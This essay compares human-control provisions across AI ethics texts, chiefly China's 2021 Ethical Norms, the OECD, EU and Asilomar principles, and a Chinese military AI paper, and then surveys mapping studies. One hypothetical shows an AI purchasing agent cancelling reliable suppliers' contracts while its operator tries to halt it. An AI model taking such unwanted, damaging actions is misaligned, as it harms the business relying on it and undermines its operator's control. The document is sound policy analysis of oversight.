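The Ethical Norms include the right to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time (有权随时中止人工智能系统的运行). This is much stronger than the right to leave an interaction with AI, because a suspended system stops for everybody. One visitor who dislikes an automated ticket gate should presumably not be able to close it to the thousand people behind. The Norms do not state who may suspend a system or who must build the means of doing so. Suspending a system "at any time" can also be difficult. Staff can switch off a ticket gate in a second and check tickets by hand, but a driverless bus on a motorway must first reach a safe place to stop.

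The last clause, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), follows the rights to refuse AI, leave it and suspend it. Its relation to those rights is ambiguous, because Chinese can join clauses with commas and leave the reader to infer the connection. If the clause gives the purpose of the rights, then AI is under human control as long as people can exercise them. If it is a further demand, the rights are not enough to meet it.

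The second reading seems better. Suppose an AI system trades electricity between power companies. Households never interact with it, so they cannot withdraw from it, and it can cause a blackout even though every company is free to stop using it. To control that system, someone has to be watching it.

### What changes in English

Many foreign readers know the Norms from one of two translations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing published *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*. This is the centre of Zeng Yi, who also led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles.

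| Chinese | Georgetown version | Beijing version |
|---|---|---|
| 充分自主决策权 | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "full power for decision-making" |
| 中止 | "terminate" | "suspend" |
| 人类控制 | "human control" | "meaningful human control" |
| 最终责任主体 (Article 3(5)) | "ultimately responsible entities" | "ultimate liable subjects" |

The Beijing version translates 中止 correctly. The word means to break off something under way, often with the possibility of resuming it. A Chinese court that orders the 中止 of a lawsuit can take the case up again later. The word for "terminate" is 终止, which is pronounced the same way, and the Georgetown translators may have confused the two. The South China Morning Post report *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* uses "discontinue", which can mean either suspending or terminating.

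The difference between terminating and suspending a system affects what an engineer has to build and how readily people would use the power. Terminating requires only an off switch, while suspending is of little use unless the system can restart safely, with its data intact and its half-finished tasks in order. But people will use a power to suspend sooner. A park manager who suspects a fault can suspend the gate for an afternoon, and would hesitate much longer before scrapping it.

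The Georgetown version is the accurate one on human control, because the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". The addition matters because "meaningful human control" is an established phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners use it to exclude control that exists only on paper, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Adding the word makes Article 3(4) a standard for the quality of control, whereas a supervisor who pays no attention might satisfy the Chinese text.

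The addition is harder to dismiss as a slip because Zeng sat on the expert committee. The English may reflect how at least one of the people involved understood the phrase. It may equally reflect Zeng's own preferences, or a wish to use a term that foreign readers would recognise. An English-language comment on China's AI ethics texts, published in China Daily in November 2022, also used "meaningful human control". Zeng has certainly expressed more worry about AI than is usual in official documents. In March 2023 Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, and told 沈 (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, that even six months would be too short to think through the risks and prevent them.

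None of this changes the Chinese text. Article 23 gives the committee as a whole the power to interpret the Norms, so a translation by one member's research centre does not count as the committee's interpretation. Anyone who cites the Norms as evidence that China has accepted "meaningful" human control is relying on the translation. The mistake is easy to make because AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a widely used database of AI policies, reproduces the Beijing version.

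### Who 人类 is

All the rights in Article 3(4) belong to 人类. The word usually means humankind, as in the official slogan "a community with a shared future for humanity" (人类命运共同体), which appears in Article 3(1). In writing about AI, it can also distinguish humans from machines, like "human" in "human driver". It is not the normal word for an individual. For individuals, the Ethical Norms use 用户 (users) in Article 16 and 自然人 (natural persons) in Article 7.

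No single meaning of 人类 fits the whole of Article 3(4). Refusing and leaving only make sense as acts of individual people, such as declining a face scan or closing a chat window. Keeping AI always under control is beyond any individual and would take companies, regulators or governments. Suspension falls between these, because the person with a reason to stop a system is often a customer, while its operators have access to the switch.

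A basic norm arguably does not need to sort this out where later articles do. Articles 16 and 19 assign refusing and leaving to users and other affected people, but no later article assigns suspension or general control to anyone in particular.

The gap matters because these people can want different things, and Article 3(1) also requires that the public interest come first. Suppose a city puts facial recognition cameras in its metro stations to find wanted criminals, and a passenger objects. The passenger can cite the right to refuse AI services, while the city can cite the priority of the public interest and its own control of the system. The Norms don't settle this conflict. A few months before they appeared, MERICS observed that Chinese debate on algorithms is framed around collective interests, which the party-state claims to be the only legitimate representative of. If so, the city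 would probably prevail, and "human control" of the cameras would in practice mean control by officials.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a later official text, applies the final clause of Article 3(4) to humankind as a whole. As quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the framework repeats the clause word for word, directly after a warning about loss of control that threatens human survival and development. The glossary's English version has "human control" rather than "meaningful human control".

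### Who answers, who intervenes and what limits officials

Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms states that humans (人类) are the "ultimately responsible" subjects (最终责任主体). Humankind as a whole cannot be taken to court, so the phrase is best read as a rule that the machine is never the responsible party. If the park's gate misidentifies a visitor and guards throw him out, the park may not escape responsibility by blaming the software. The Shanghai guidelines of 2019 had taken a similar position by calling AI products tools.

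The article calls for people to clarify the responsibilities of those involved, set up an accountability mechanism and not evade investigation, but it does not settle whether the park, the gate's manufacturer or the guards should answer for the mistake. The word "liable" in the Beijing version makes the article look more like a legal rule than it is. 责任 can mean legal liability, but it also covers moral responsibility and duties in general, and a text without legal force can't make anyone liable.

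Article 17 of the Ethical Norms comes closest to describing human oversight. Suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to users' feedback, and be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene in a system in accordance with laws and regulations. The supplier's role is thus to help someone else intervene. If the system controls a park's entrance gate, "relevant parties" could cover the park's managers, who are responsible for the site, or a regulator who has ordered the gate closed. The reference to laws and regulations suggests that whoever intervenes needs some legal basis, which a dissatisfied visitor may lack.

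The duty to assist is more realistic than a bare right to suspend, because a park that bought its gate from a specialist firm may not know how to stop it without trapping visitors inside. Under Article 22, users should also master the skills they need to operate and maintain AI products and to handle emergencies. Since operators count as users, a park should have staff who know what to do when the gate fails. The Norms are weaker than Article 5 of the Joint Pledge in one respect, because they never require that humans be able to take over a system's work.

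The text mostly instructs companies and consumers, but Article 7 covers those who manage AI, including a ministry that drafts AI standards or inspects a company. It calls for clear limits on their powers and regular procedures for exercising those powers. It also forbids improper uses of power that infringe the rights of people and organisations, including their privacy, freedom and dignity.

Article 7 probably does not cover police who search a crowd with facial recognition, because they are operating an AI product, which Article 2 classifies as use. The limits on use are less specific about power. Users must avoid accidentally harming other people's lawful rights and must not break the law or endanger national security. The right not to use AI does not help a pedestrian under a police camera, who isn't using anything. Article 7 therefore restrains officials more clearly as rule-makers and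 supervisors of AI than as its operators, although foreign critics most want restraint on state surveillance.

### No enforcer, penalties or named overseer

The Norms contain several prohibitions, including one on products that violate laws or ethical norms, but no penalties. CSET's translators noted at the time that the text also specifies no method of enforcement. Article 23 authorizes the committee to interpret the Norms and guide their implementation, but not to inspect or punish companies. Under Article 24, government departments, companies, universities and associations "may" (可) write their own more detailed norms.

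The Ethical Norms also do not name an overseer. Article 12, much like the earlier Governance Principles, calls for developers to make AI systems gradually "supervisable", but no article requires anyone to appoint a supervisor, give that person enough time or check whether they catch errors. A company could comply with every article on supply without making anyone responsible for deciding when a system should stop.

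Despite these omissions, the Norms are not a draft, and under Article 25 they took effect on the day of publication. AGORA lists them as proposed by the central government but not yet enacted. Its categories are designed for legislation, which a parliament or ministry first proposes and then adopts, and a committee's ethical norms do not go through those stages. AGORA also describes the Norms as applying primarily to the private sector, which fits most of the articles but not Article 7.

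### How analysts read the Norms in 2021

Controllability is the fourth of six basic requirements in the Ethical Norms, after welfare, fairness and privacy, and nothing in Article 3 gives it priority over them. Early reports nevertheless treated it as central. OpenGov Asia's *China develops code of ethics to regulate artificial intelligence* (2021) said that the Norms put humans' "full power of decision" over machines first.

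The South China Morning Post connected the Norms with the Chinese government's campaign against the power of large technology companies. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told the newspaper that they were "a clear message to tech giants" whose businesses depend on recommendation algorithms. This interpretation fits the provisions on letting users leave, since a video app earns more the longer people watch and would lose money if they could easily turn off its recommendations.

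Arcesati also thought that China was choosing a "heavy-handed model", in which the state actively manages the long-term social effects of AI, and called Chinese officials remarkably forward-looking. "Heavy-handed" makes more sense as a judgement about the direction of policy than as a description of the Norms alone, which companies could ignore without formal consequence. But Chinese technology companies in 2021 had reason to treat a document from a ministry's committee as a warning of rules to come.

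Kaushik's commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *AI Ethics* (2021), was much harsher. Kaushik was mystified that China had published an ethics code at all, given its record of surveillance in Xinjiang, predicted that companies would find the duties in Article 3(4) extremely burdensome, and called the text loosely drafted and apparently rushed.

Some complaints about the drafting stem from a bad translation. Kaushik quotes the Norms as saying that officials should "rush for quick success", but Article 5 says they should not. Kaushik also mocks the phrase "inclusiveness and inclusiveness", which translates two different Chinese words, one for sharing benefits widely (普惠性) and one for including people (包容性). Other objections also apply to the Chinese original. The Norms do not define "ultimately responsible subject", and they give companies no guidance on how far the right to suspend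 goes.

Whether the warning about burdens holds depends on who may suspend a system. If every user could suspend a whole system, no company could run a service or comply with the article. If users may only refuse and leave, while operators suspend, the burden is moderate. A company has to build an exit, a safe way to pause and some alternative for those who opt out.

### Weapons under human control

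In December 2021 China used some of the same vocabulary in a position paper on military AI, which it submitted to a review conference of the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Xinhua (2021), Li Song, the Chinese ambassador for disarmament, described the paper as China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

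The official English text of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on states to keep relevant weapon systems "under human control" and to work towards "human suspension at any time". States should also treat humans as the final subject of responsibility, set up accountability mechanisms and train operators. Article 3 of the Norms had included human control, suspension and ultimate responsibility less than three months earlier. The paper omits the rights to refuse and to leave, which would make little sense for people targeted by a weapon.

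The paper's demand for suspension is weaker than the one in the Norms because states must make efforts but need not succeed. A practical reason is that an armed drone that loses its radio link over enemy territory can no longer receive an order to stop, even if its designers provided for one. The paper does not go as far as forbidding such a drone to attack anything after losing contact.

The paper also calls for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle, taking account of the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. This qualification leaves room for weapons such as a ship's anti-missile gun, which has to fire within seconds. Few navies would accept a rule that a sailor must approve each shot. But the qualification also lets a government argue that jamming or the speed of battle makes very little interaction necessary. The paper doesn't define which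 weapon systems are "relevant" or require a human decision before each attack.

SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports that Li also used the occasion to oppose using AI to seek absolute military superiority or undermine other countries' sovereignty. Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, concludes that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible international player. That is plausible, and the paper would serve this purpose without committing anyone to anything. AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) lists the paper as "enacted", although it is a set of requests to governments, including China's own.

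China has kept to the main points since 2021. In March 2026, Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin again called for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control. Jiang was responding to a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

A 2025 submission to the UN by China still makes 人类 (humankind) the ultimately responsible subject, but uses 人, the ordinary word for a person or people, for those who must control weapon systems. An individual commander or operator can be called 人 but not 人类, so this wording comes closer to requiring control by a particular person.

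## The provisions side by side

The table compares the seven principle sets on the five questions about human control and includes both versions of the OECD text. Words in quotation marks come directly from the texts, translated where the original is Chinese.

| Text | Who holds control? | Over what? | At which moment? | By what means? | Who must make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | "Humans" | "Decisions" | Before handing them over | Choosing "how and whether to delegate" | Nobody in particular |
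| EU guidelines, 2019 | Users, overseers, public enforcers | One decision, a system or its wider effects | Depends on the loop model | Intervening, monitoring, deciding on use | Developers and deployers |
| OECD, 2019 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Throughout the lifecycle | "Capacity for human determination" | "AI actors" |
| OECD, 2024 | Unspecified | For overrides, harmful or misbehaving systems | Throughout the lifecycle; overrides "as needed" | "Agency and oversight"; override, repair, retirement | "AI actors"; for overrides, nobody in particular |
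| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Users, for revocation only | AI systems; users' data and services | During development; in "unexpected circumstances" | "Controllability"; revocation | Developers; for revocation, nobody in particular |
| Joint Pledge (draft), 2019 | "Humans" | "The system" | Throughout the lifecycle; takeover "promptly" | Supervision and takeover | Signatories |
| Governance Principles, 2019 | Nobody in particular | AI systems | "Gradually" | "Controllability", "supervisability" | Nobody in particular |
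| Ethical Norms, 2021 | "Humans"; users, for refusing and leaving | Services, interactions, systems | "At any time", for leaving and suspending | Refusing, leaving, suspending | Suppliers, for the exit and for help with interventions |

In five of the eight rows, the first column of answers lists either "humans" or no holder. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the SCMP that the Norms were the first "specification" on AI ethics from the Chinese government, which had previously issued only high-level principles. "Specification" is a fair description of the exit for users, which suppliers have to build, but it fits suspension less well because the Norms do not specify who should provide the means to suspend a system.

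Someone whom an AI system has harmed may also get more help from provisions on explanation, fairness or data than from those on control.

### A refused loan

A baker applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's AI system, which it bought from a software firm, rejects the application within seconds. A loan officer who knows the bakery thinks the system has mistaken a seasonal dip in sales for a decline. No one could sue under any of the principle sets, so a "claim" here means only an argument based on the text.

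The baker wants to know why the bank refused her and to get the decision changed. Under the OECD's 2019 text, the bank would give her plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind the refusal so that she could challenge it, for example by answering that her sales fall every January. The 2024 version adds the sources of the data to this explanation, but AI actors need to give the explanation only "where feasible and useful". They must still give her enough information to challenge the decision. The EU guidelines go further, because their principle of fairness includes effective redress as well as the ability to contest a decision, and the organisation accountable for the decision must be identifiable.

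The Asilomar AI Principles offer her less. Principle 7 requires that it be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm, but it does not entitle her to an explanation. Principle 12 gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate. She could use it to check the sales figures, but not to demand a new decision.

The Chinese texts of 2019 would help her mainly before she applied. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for informed consent about a system's impact on people's rights and interests. The Governance Principles call for notice of "possible risks and impacts", in New America's translation. The Joint Pledge requires a system's decisions to be explainable but doesn't specify to whom. It also commits signatories to keep testing their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. That commitment would matter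 if the system had marked her down for her age. None of the three texts provides a way to challenge a refusal.

The Ethical Norms are also most useful to her before the decision, when the bank should tell her that it uses AI and she could decline the automated assessment. Leaving the "AI mode" changes nothing once the system has refused her. Suppliers should deal with users' feedback promptly, but no article entitles her to reasons or a second decision.

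The loan officer wants to approve the loan. The OECD's 2019 phrase "capacity for human determination" is the most useful to the officer, although the bank can reply that it was only an example of a safeguard. The 2024 wording is less useful because a manager's monthly review would satisfy it. Under the EU guidelines, the officer could correct the refusal if the bank had chosen the human-in-the-loop model, but not necessarily if it had chosen one of the other two models.

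The Joint Pledge gives the officer a weak basis for asking to take over the case, because it provides for takeover in order to prevent loss of control, and a system that turns down cautious-looking cases may be doing what the bank wanted. The Beijing principles have the same weakness, since they call for users to make a system work as designed. The Governance Principles call for a system that somebody can supervise, but the bank doesn't have to choose the officer. Asilomar's principle 16 doesn't help either, because the bank has already chosen to delegate.

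Under the Ethical Norms, both the officer and the officer's superiors could claim the "full power" to decide. Article 21 is more practical. Under the version in AGORA, people who use AI should report technical flaws, gaps in the law and outdated regulation to the parties concerned and help solve the problem. The officer could rely on it to report the seasonal error to the software firm, and arguably to the regulator.

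The bank could cite most of the texts in its defence. It satisfies Asilomar principle 16 because its managers chose to delegate. It can argue under the OECD principles that its safeguards suit a small loan, and under the Beijing and Governance principles that its system is more controllable than last year's. It has made no commitment under the Joint Pledge unless it signed it. The EU guidelines are harder to satisfy. The bank could try to make up for light oversight with extensive testing, but it would have to explain why light oversight is acceptable for a decision that affects someone's livelihood.

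The bank also has claims against the software firm. The Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles both call for clear responsibilities, so the bank could ask the firm to state its share of them. The OECD's 2024 text adds cooperation with suppliers on managing risks. Under the Ethical Norms, the bank is a user because it bought the system, and probably also a supplier because it operates an AI service for customers. It can therefore expect the firm to help with an intervention, and it owes the baker notice and a way to exit the service.

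The impersonal wording of the 2019 Chinese texts is less of a drawback for the regulator, because an inspector needs records and test results more than direct control of the system. Both the Beijing and the Governance principles call for systems to be auditable and traceable. The Joint Pledge calls for the responsible party to be promptly identifiable when harm occurs. The OECD asks for traceability so that AI actors can respond to inquiries, and the EU guidelines state that enforcers should be able to exercise oversight within their mandate. Asilomar's principle 8 provides for a human authority to audit explanations, but only in judicial decisions, so it does not cover a bank.

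Under Article 17 of the Ethical Norms, the regulator could demand help in intervening if it has a legal basis. The bank could cite Article 7 in response, which requires clear limits on the power of those who manage AI. If the regulator suspended all automated lending because of one baker's complaint, the bank could reasonably argue that this was improper.

### An agent that its operator wants to halt

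A purchasing manager at a wholesaler tells an AI agent to reduce costs. On the second day, she sees that it has started canceling contracts with reliable suppliers, and she wants to stop it.

The Ethical Norms are the clearest here. The manager operates the agent herself, so she can suspend it "at any time" without showing that it has done any harm. It is doubtful whether a bank's customer has the same right over the bank's system.

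The OECD's 2024 text would also cover her, even before the shelves are empty, because it applies to "undesired behaviour" as well as to undue harm. However, it requires a mechanism for overriding the agent only "as appropriate". The 2019 text had no override clause. It mentioned ending a system's operation only in its definition of the AI lifecycle, which said that a decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is running, but did not require a mechanism for shutting it down.

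The EU guidelines let a human in command decide when to use the agent and when to stop using it. The 2020 assessment list includes a question about a stop button. The European Commission describes the list as a practical tool for developers and deployers, and a developer who answers "no" does not break any rule.

The manager could argue from principle 16 that choosing "whether to delegate" is a continuing choice, so she may take the task back. This is a generous reading, and it would permit her to halt the agent but not provide a means of doing so. Principle 22, on self-improving systems, would not normally cover a purchasing agent.

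The Governance Principles call for the agent's controllability to improve over time, which does not help the wholesaler on the second day. The Beijing principles are more useful to her than they were to the loan officer. Cancelled contracts presumably count as "unexpected circumstances", so she, as a user, should be able to revoke the service.

Halting the agent leaves the wholesaler with cancelled contracts and no replacements. Only the Joint Pledge expressly deals with this stage, because it provides for a human to take over from the agent, and that person would continue the purchasing. In New America's translation, the takeover should also be prompt, so the manager would need an up-to-date record of what the agent has cancelled and ordered. The compensation plans the Ethical Norms require of suppliers might pay for the damage but wouldn't replace the missing stock.

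The EU and OECD texts are most useful to the baker, who has no authority over the system and needs a way to make the bank reconsider. The Ethical Norms and the Joint Pledge are most useful to the purchasing manager, who already has that authority and needs a control that works.

### What the texts agree on

All the texts rank humans above AI systems. None lets a system overrule people for its own purposes, and none holds the system responsible for harm. Under the Asilomar principles, AI pursues objectives that humans choose. The OECD principles make AI actors accountable for the systems they work with, the Beijing principles say that AI research should "serve humanity", and the Ethical Norms make humans ultimately responsible.

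The second point of agreement, that someone must be able to intervene, covers at most seven of the eight versions, some more firmly than others. The EU guidelines, the OECD's 2024 text, the Joint Pledge and the Ethical Norms all provide for intervention in a running system. The OECD's 2019 text gives it as an example of a safeguard. The Governance Principles only imply it, since a system is hardly controllable if nobody can intervene, and the Beijing principles go no further than the revocation of services. Principle 16 does not mention intervention.

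Few of the texts also require someone to monitor the system. If the bank gave every loan officer an override button but too many cases to have time to use it, the baker would have no clear ground for objecting under most of the texts.

### How the wording differs

The provisions differ most on whether the amount of control depends on the risk. Under the EU guidelines, the degree of oversight can vary with a system's area of application and potential risk, so a film recommender needs less oversight than the bank's lending system. The OECD's phrase "appropriate to the context" has a similar effect, although context is broader than risk and could include cost or custom.

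The Ethical Norms apply the right to suspend "at any time" equally to the film recommender, the lending system and a hospital's patient monitor. The committee may well have left out a qualifier deliberately, since it included one in the provision that suppliers should offer vulnerable groups alternatives "as needed" ("as necessary" in CSET's translation).

An ungraded right helps whoever invokes it, because a company cannot argue that its product is too harmless to need a switch. But any workable reading of the Norms needs exceptions, so whoever interprets them must make the judgement that the EU and OECD texts openly allow for. The firmer wording is better for the purchasing manager, but the graded wording is better for a patient whose monitor another patient wants to suspend.

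The provisions also differ in when control applies. Asilomar's principle 16 concerns only delegation, which happens before the AI system makes a decision. The EU guidelines cover design, operation and the decision whether to use AI at all. The Ethical Norms let people refuse a service at the start, or leave or suspend it later.

The texts also differ in whether they treat control as something people do or as a quality of the system. Most of the Chinese texts of 2019 treat it as a quality of the system. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes "the safety, reliability and controllability of AI" among the aims of the whole document. The Joint Pledge and the Ethical Norms call for both human control and controllable systems. This difference therefore separates the Governance Principles from the Ethical Norms, which the same committee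 wrote, at least as clearly as it separates China from Europe.

Finally, the verbs differ in strength. Asilomar and the OECD mostly use "should", whereas the Joint Pledge and Article 3(4) of the Norms use "ensure", which makes the Chinese wording the firmest. None of the texts is law, so firm wording reflects what the drafters were willing to publish and doesn't guarantee what a bank will do.

### Whether only the Western texts protect individuals

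The rights to refuse and to leave are a good test of the common claim that Western AI principles protect the individual and Chinese ones do not, because these rights belong to a single person, who may want something different from everyone else.

The claim is wrong about these two rights. The Ethical Norms state both, and under them suppliers must provide a simple way to opt out and users should respect other people's right not to use AI. The Asilomar principles and both versions of the OECD text contain neither right. The EU expert group dropped its draft's broad right to opt out, and the final guidelines offer a human alternative only where fundamental rights require one. The Chinese text therefore gives the strongest support to a person who wants to avoid AI simply because they dislike dealing with machines.

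These rights belong to individuals despite the collective word 人类 in Article 3(4), but an authority might override a refusal by citing the public interest, which the Norms put first. The EU guidelines also allow limits on fundamental rights, but only if they are necessary in a democratic society to respect the rights of others. That test gives the individual more grounds to contest a limit than a general priority for the public interest does.

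The claim is more accurate about what happens after a decision. The OECD and EU texts let people challenge a result, and the Norms have no equivalent. Asilomar also lacks a right to challenge, so the difference isn't simply between China and the West. Asilomar's individual protections are mostly about data and liberty. Its principle 13 forbids applications of AI to personal data that "unreasonably curtail" people's freedom. The Chinese texts of 2019 also address individual rights. The Governance Principles mention a right to know and a right to choose in connection with personal information, and the Joint Pledge lists freedom and dignity as basic rights.

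The Norms are therefore better for the baker before she applies, and the OECD principles are better after the bank has refused her. The EU guidelines come closest to offering both kinds of protection, but to have a person assess her application from the start, she has to show that her fundamental rights require it.

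## What studies of many AI principles found

A close comparison of seven texts doesn't show how typical they are. Researchers have tried to measure this with mapping studies, in which they collect many sets of principles, mark the passages on each theme and count the documents that contain it. Two of these studies found human control in 57% and 69% of their documents. Another has no theme called human control, and its most comparable figure is 40%.

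### From a web search to a percentage

The 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues covered 84 documents. The team first found 27 through four web pages that list AI guidelines, then 28 more by searching Google for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". References in those documents led to another 17, and the team added 12 that it came across before closing the collection on 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, deal explicitly with AI and take a moral position on what people should do. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

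The next step was coding, which means attaching a short label to each relevant passage. One researcher assigned 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these into categories and merged the ones that overlapped, which left eleven principles. Finally, they counted how many documents mentioned each principle. A document counted once for a principle, whether it devoted a chapter to it or a single line.

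Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84. Human control is not among the eleven principles, but the documents may still have discussed it, because the coders counted only what fit their categories.

### Where each study put human control

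The earliest of the main studies treated control as a part of safety. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, searched for keywords in 27 principle sets, 13 of them from academic and non-profit bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. (Zeng Yi led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles a few months later.) They chose ten topics and gave each a list of keywords. To catch related words, they used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from the way words occur in a large body of text, here news articles. The similarity of two words with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

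cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A value near 1 means that people use the two words in much the same way. For each keyword, the team ranked other words by this measure and accepted them in order until one clearly meant something else. The team counted a principle set as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's words.

The study counts "human control", "under control" and "controllability" as keywords for safety, along with "test" and "verification". A text that covers only testing therefore gets the same credit as one that covers only human control, and the study has no separate figure for control.

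Jobin and colleagues cover human oversight under several principles. The closest is freedom and autonomy, which they found in 34 documents. It includes choice, consent and self-determination, but also freedom of expression and freedom from surveillance. They discuss oversight under transparency, justice and the avoidance of harm, and the right to appeal a decision under justice. They also place "non-subversion", the title of Asilomar's principle on the power of those who control advanced AI, under the avoidance of harm. The figure of 34 is therefore not a count of documents that call for human control, since some of the 34 may not mention it and other documents that call for it may not be among them.

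*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) identified eight themes in 36 documents. One was "human control of technology", which includes human review of automated decisions and the ability to opt out of them. According to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), the 2020 study found this theme in 69% of the documents, tied with the promotion of human values for the lowest share of the eight. Fairness appeared in all 36.

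*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) found "human oversight, control, auditing" in 12 of 21 guidelines and "human autonomy" in seven. The first category is broad, since a guideline that calls for outside auditors to inspect an algorithm's records could qualify without letting anyone intervene. A later version covers 22 guidelines, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives its figure for oversight as 54%, so the number of guidelines in that category probably stayed at 12.

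Corrêa and colleagues assembled the largest of these collections, 200 documents from 37 countries, and identified at least 17 principles in it. Their coders started from a list that included auditability, freedom and autonomy, and "human-centeredness", but not human control. The collection also includes binding regulations, so the totals cover more than sets of principles.

| Study | Documents | Chinese documents | Where human control counts | Reported share |
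|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 1 | Under safety | No separate figure |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | None | Partly under freedom and autonomy | 40% for freedom and autonomy |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 1 | "Human oversight, control, auditing" | 57% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | At least 1 | "Human control of technology" | 69% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Only those available in translation | No theme on the coders' first list | No separate figure |

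### One Chinese sentence under different schemes

The findings of these studies depend heavily on the categories they use. For example, Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms combines the rights to refuse AI, stop using it and suspend it with a requirement for constant human control, so it could fit more than one category.

Fjeld and colleagues' scheme puts the whole sentence from the Norms under human control, with refusing and leaving as ways of opting out and the rest as control in general. Jobin and colleagues would have had to divide the sentence. Refusing and leaving fit "choice" and "self-determination", so the Norms would count as mentioning freedom and autonomy. Suspension has no obvious place in that category. A coder might file it under safety, which belongs to avoiding harm, or might not label it at all. Zeng and colleagues' keyword search would find "human control" and record it under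 safety, and Hagendorff would probably mark both of his relevant categories.

Fjeld and colleagues would count a text that said only that AI must remain under human control as control, but the other survey would not count it as freedom and autonomy. The reverse would be true of a text that asked only for informed consent to the use of personal data. The gap between 69% and 40% is therefore very weak evidence that the second collection of documents put less emphasis on control.

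Hagendorff's table of 21 guidelines shows how the definition of human control affects how often it is found in the same documents. Requiring marks for both oversight and autonomy would give six guidelines (29%), while accepting a mark for either would give 13 (62%).

Hagendorff marked an issue as covered only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, and disregarded isolated mentions unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. This sensibly avoids penalising short texts, but it means that one sentence is enough in the Asilomar principles (646 words by Hagendorff's count) and may not be enough in an engineers' guideline of 108,092 words.

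The results also depend on which documents a study includes. In Hagendorff's table, five of the eight guidelines from science are marked for oversight, but only three of the eight from industry. These numbers are too small to prove much about companies, but they show that a collection with more company principles could easily have a lower share for human control. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), which examined 112 documents from 25 countries, also stresses differences between sectors, whereas earlier studies had stressed consensus.

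Hagendorff's explanation for the order of the themes is that guidelines most often mention problems that have technical fixes, such as privacy and fairness. Oversight would then rank lower because it takes staff, time and authority. But "common good, sustainability, well-being" has no technical fix either, and it appears in 15 guidelines, three more than oversight.

### How few Chinese texts the studies contain

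The only Chinese text that Zeng and colleagues analysed was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, hosted on their own institute's website. Jobin and colleagues cite that study, but the text is not among the 84 documents they reviewed, perhaps because they wanted documents from institutions. None of the 84 came from a Chinese issuer, whereas 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents a month before the Beijing AI Principles appeared.

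Hagendorff included the Beijing principles, which he labelled the "AI principles of China", because he wanted one text for each of the three AI "superpowers" (China, the EU and the United States). The Joint Pledge, which demands prompt takeover, would have given a different impression. Fjeld and colleagues covered at least one Chinese government text, a 2018 white paper on AI standardisation.

The Ethical Norms of September 2021 came too late for all of these studies, and for Schiff and colleagues, whose documents end in mid-2019. Corrêa and colleagues covered publications from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, so the Norms fell within their period. But the team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so a Chinese text could enter the collection only in translation. The coding of the Norms could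 then have depended on which of the two English versions the team read, since only one has the word "meaningful" before "human control".

Corrêa and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for using small samples, selecting documents by popularity and not publishing their data in a form that would let others repeat the work. They took documents from two public lists, AlgorithmWatch's inventory (167 entries) and Zeng and colleagues' platform (90), and added more through web searches. They released the resulting database, which makes their work easier to check but does not remove the bias in the lists. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, points out that AlgorithmWatch's inventory has far fewer guidelines from China than from the EU or the United States, and argues that this is not a sign of a lack of debate in China.

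Newer work has not filled the gap. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares whole governance frameworks, and it still cites Fjeld and colleagues, Jobin and colleagues, and Zeng's platform for an overview of AI principles.

### The same consensus in a Chinese review

A Chinese review, *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems* (2021), does take the Ethical Norms into account. Zhang, Zhang and Tan, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a legal scholar at Renmin University, count more than 40 AI ethics guidelines, but acknowledge that the count is incomplete. They find a "high degree of consensus" (高度共识) on five values: putting people first (以人为本), promoting innovation, ensuring safety and security, protecting privacy and clarifying responsibility.

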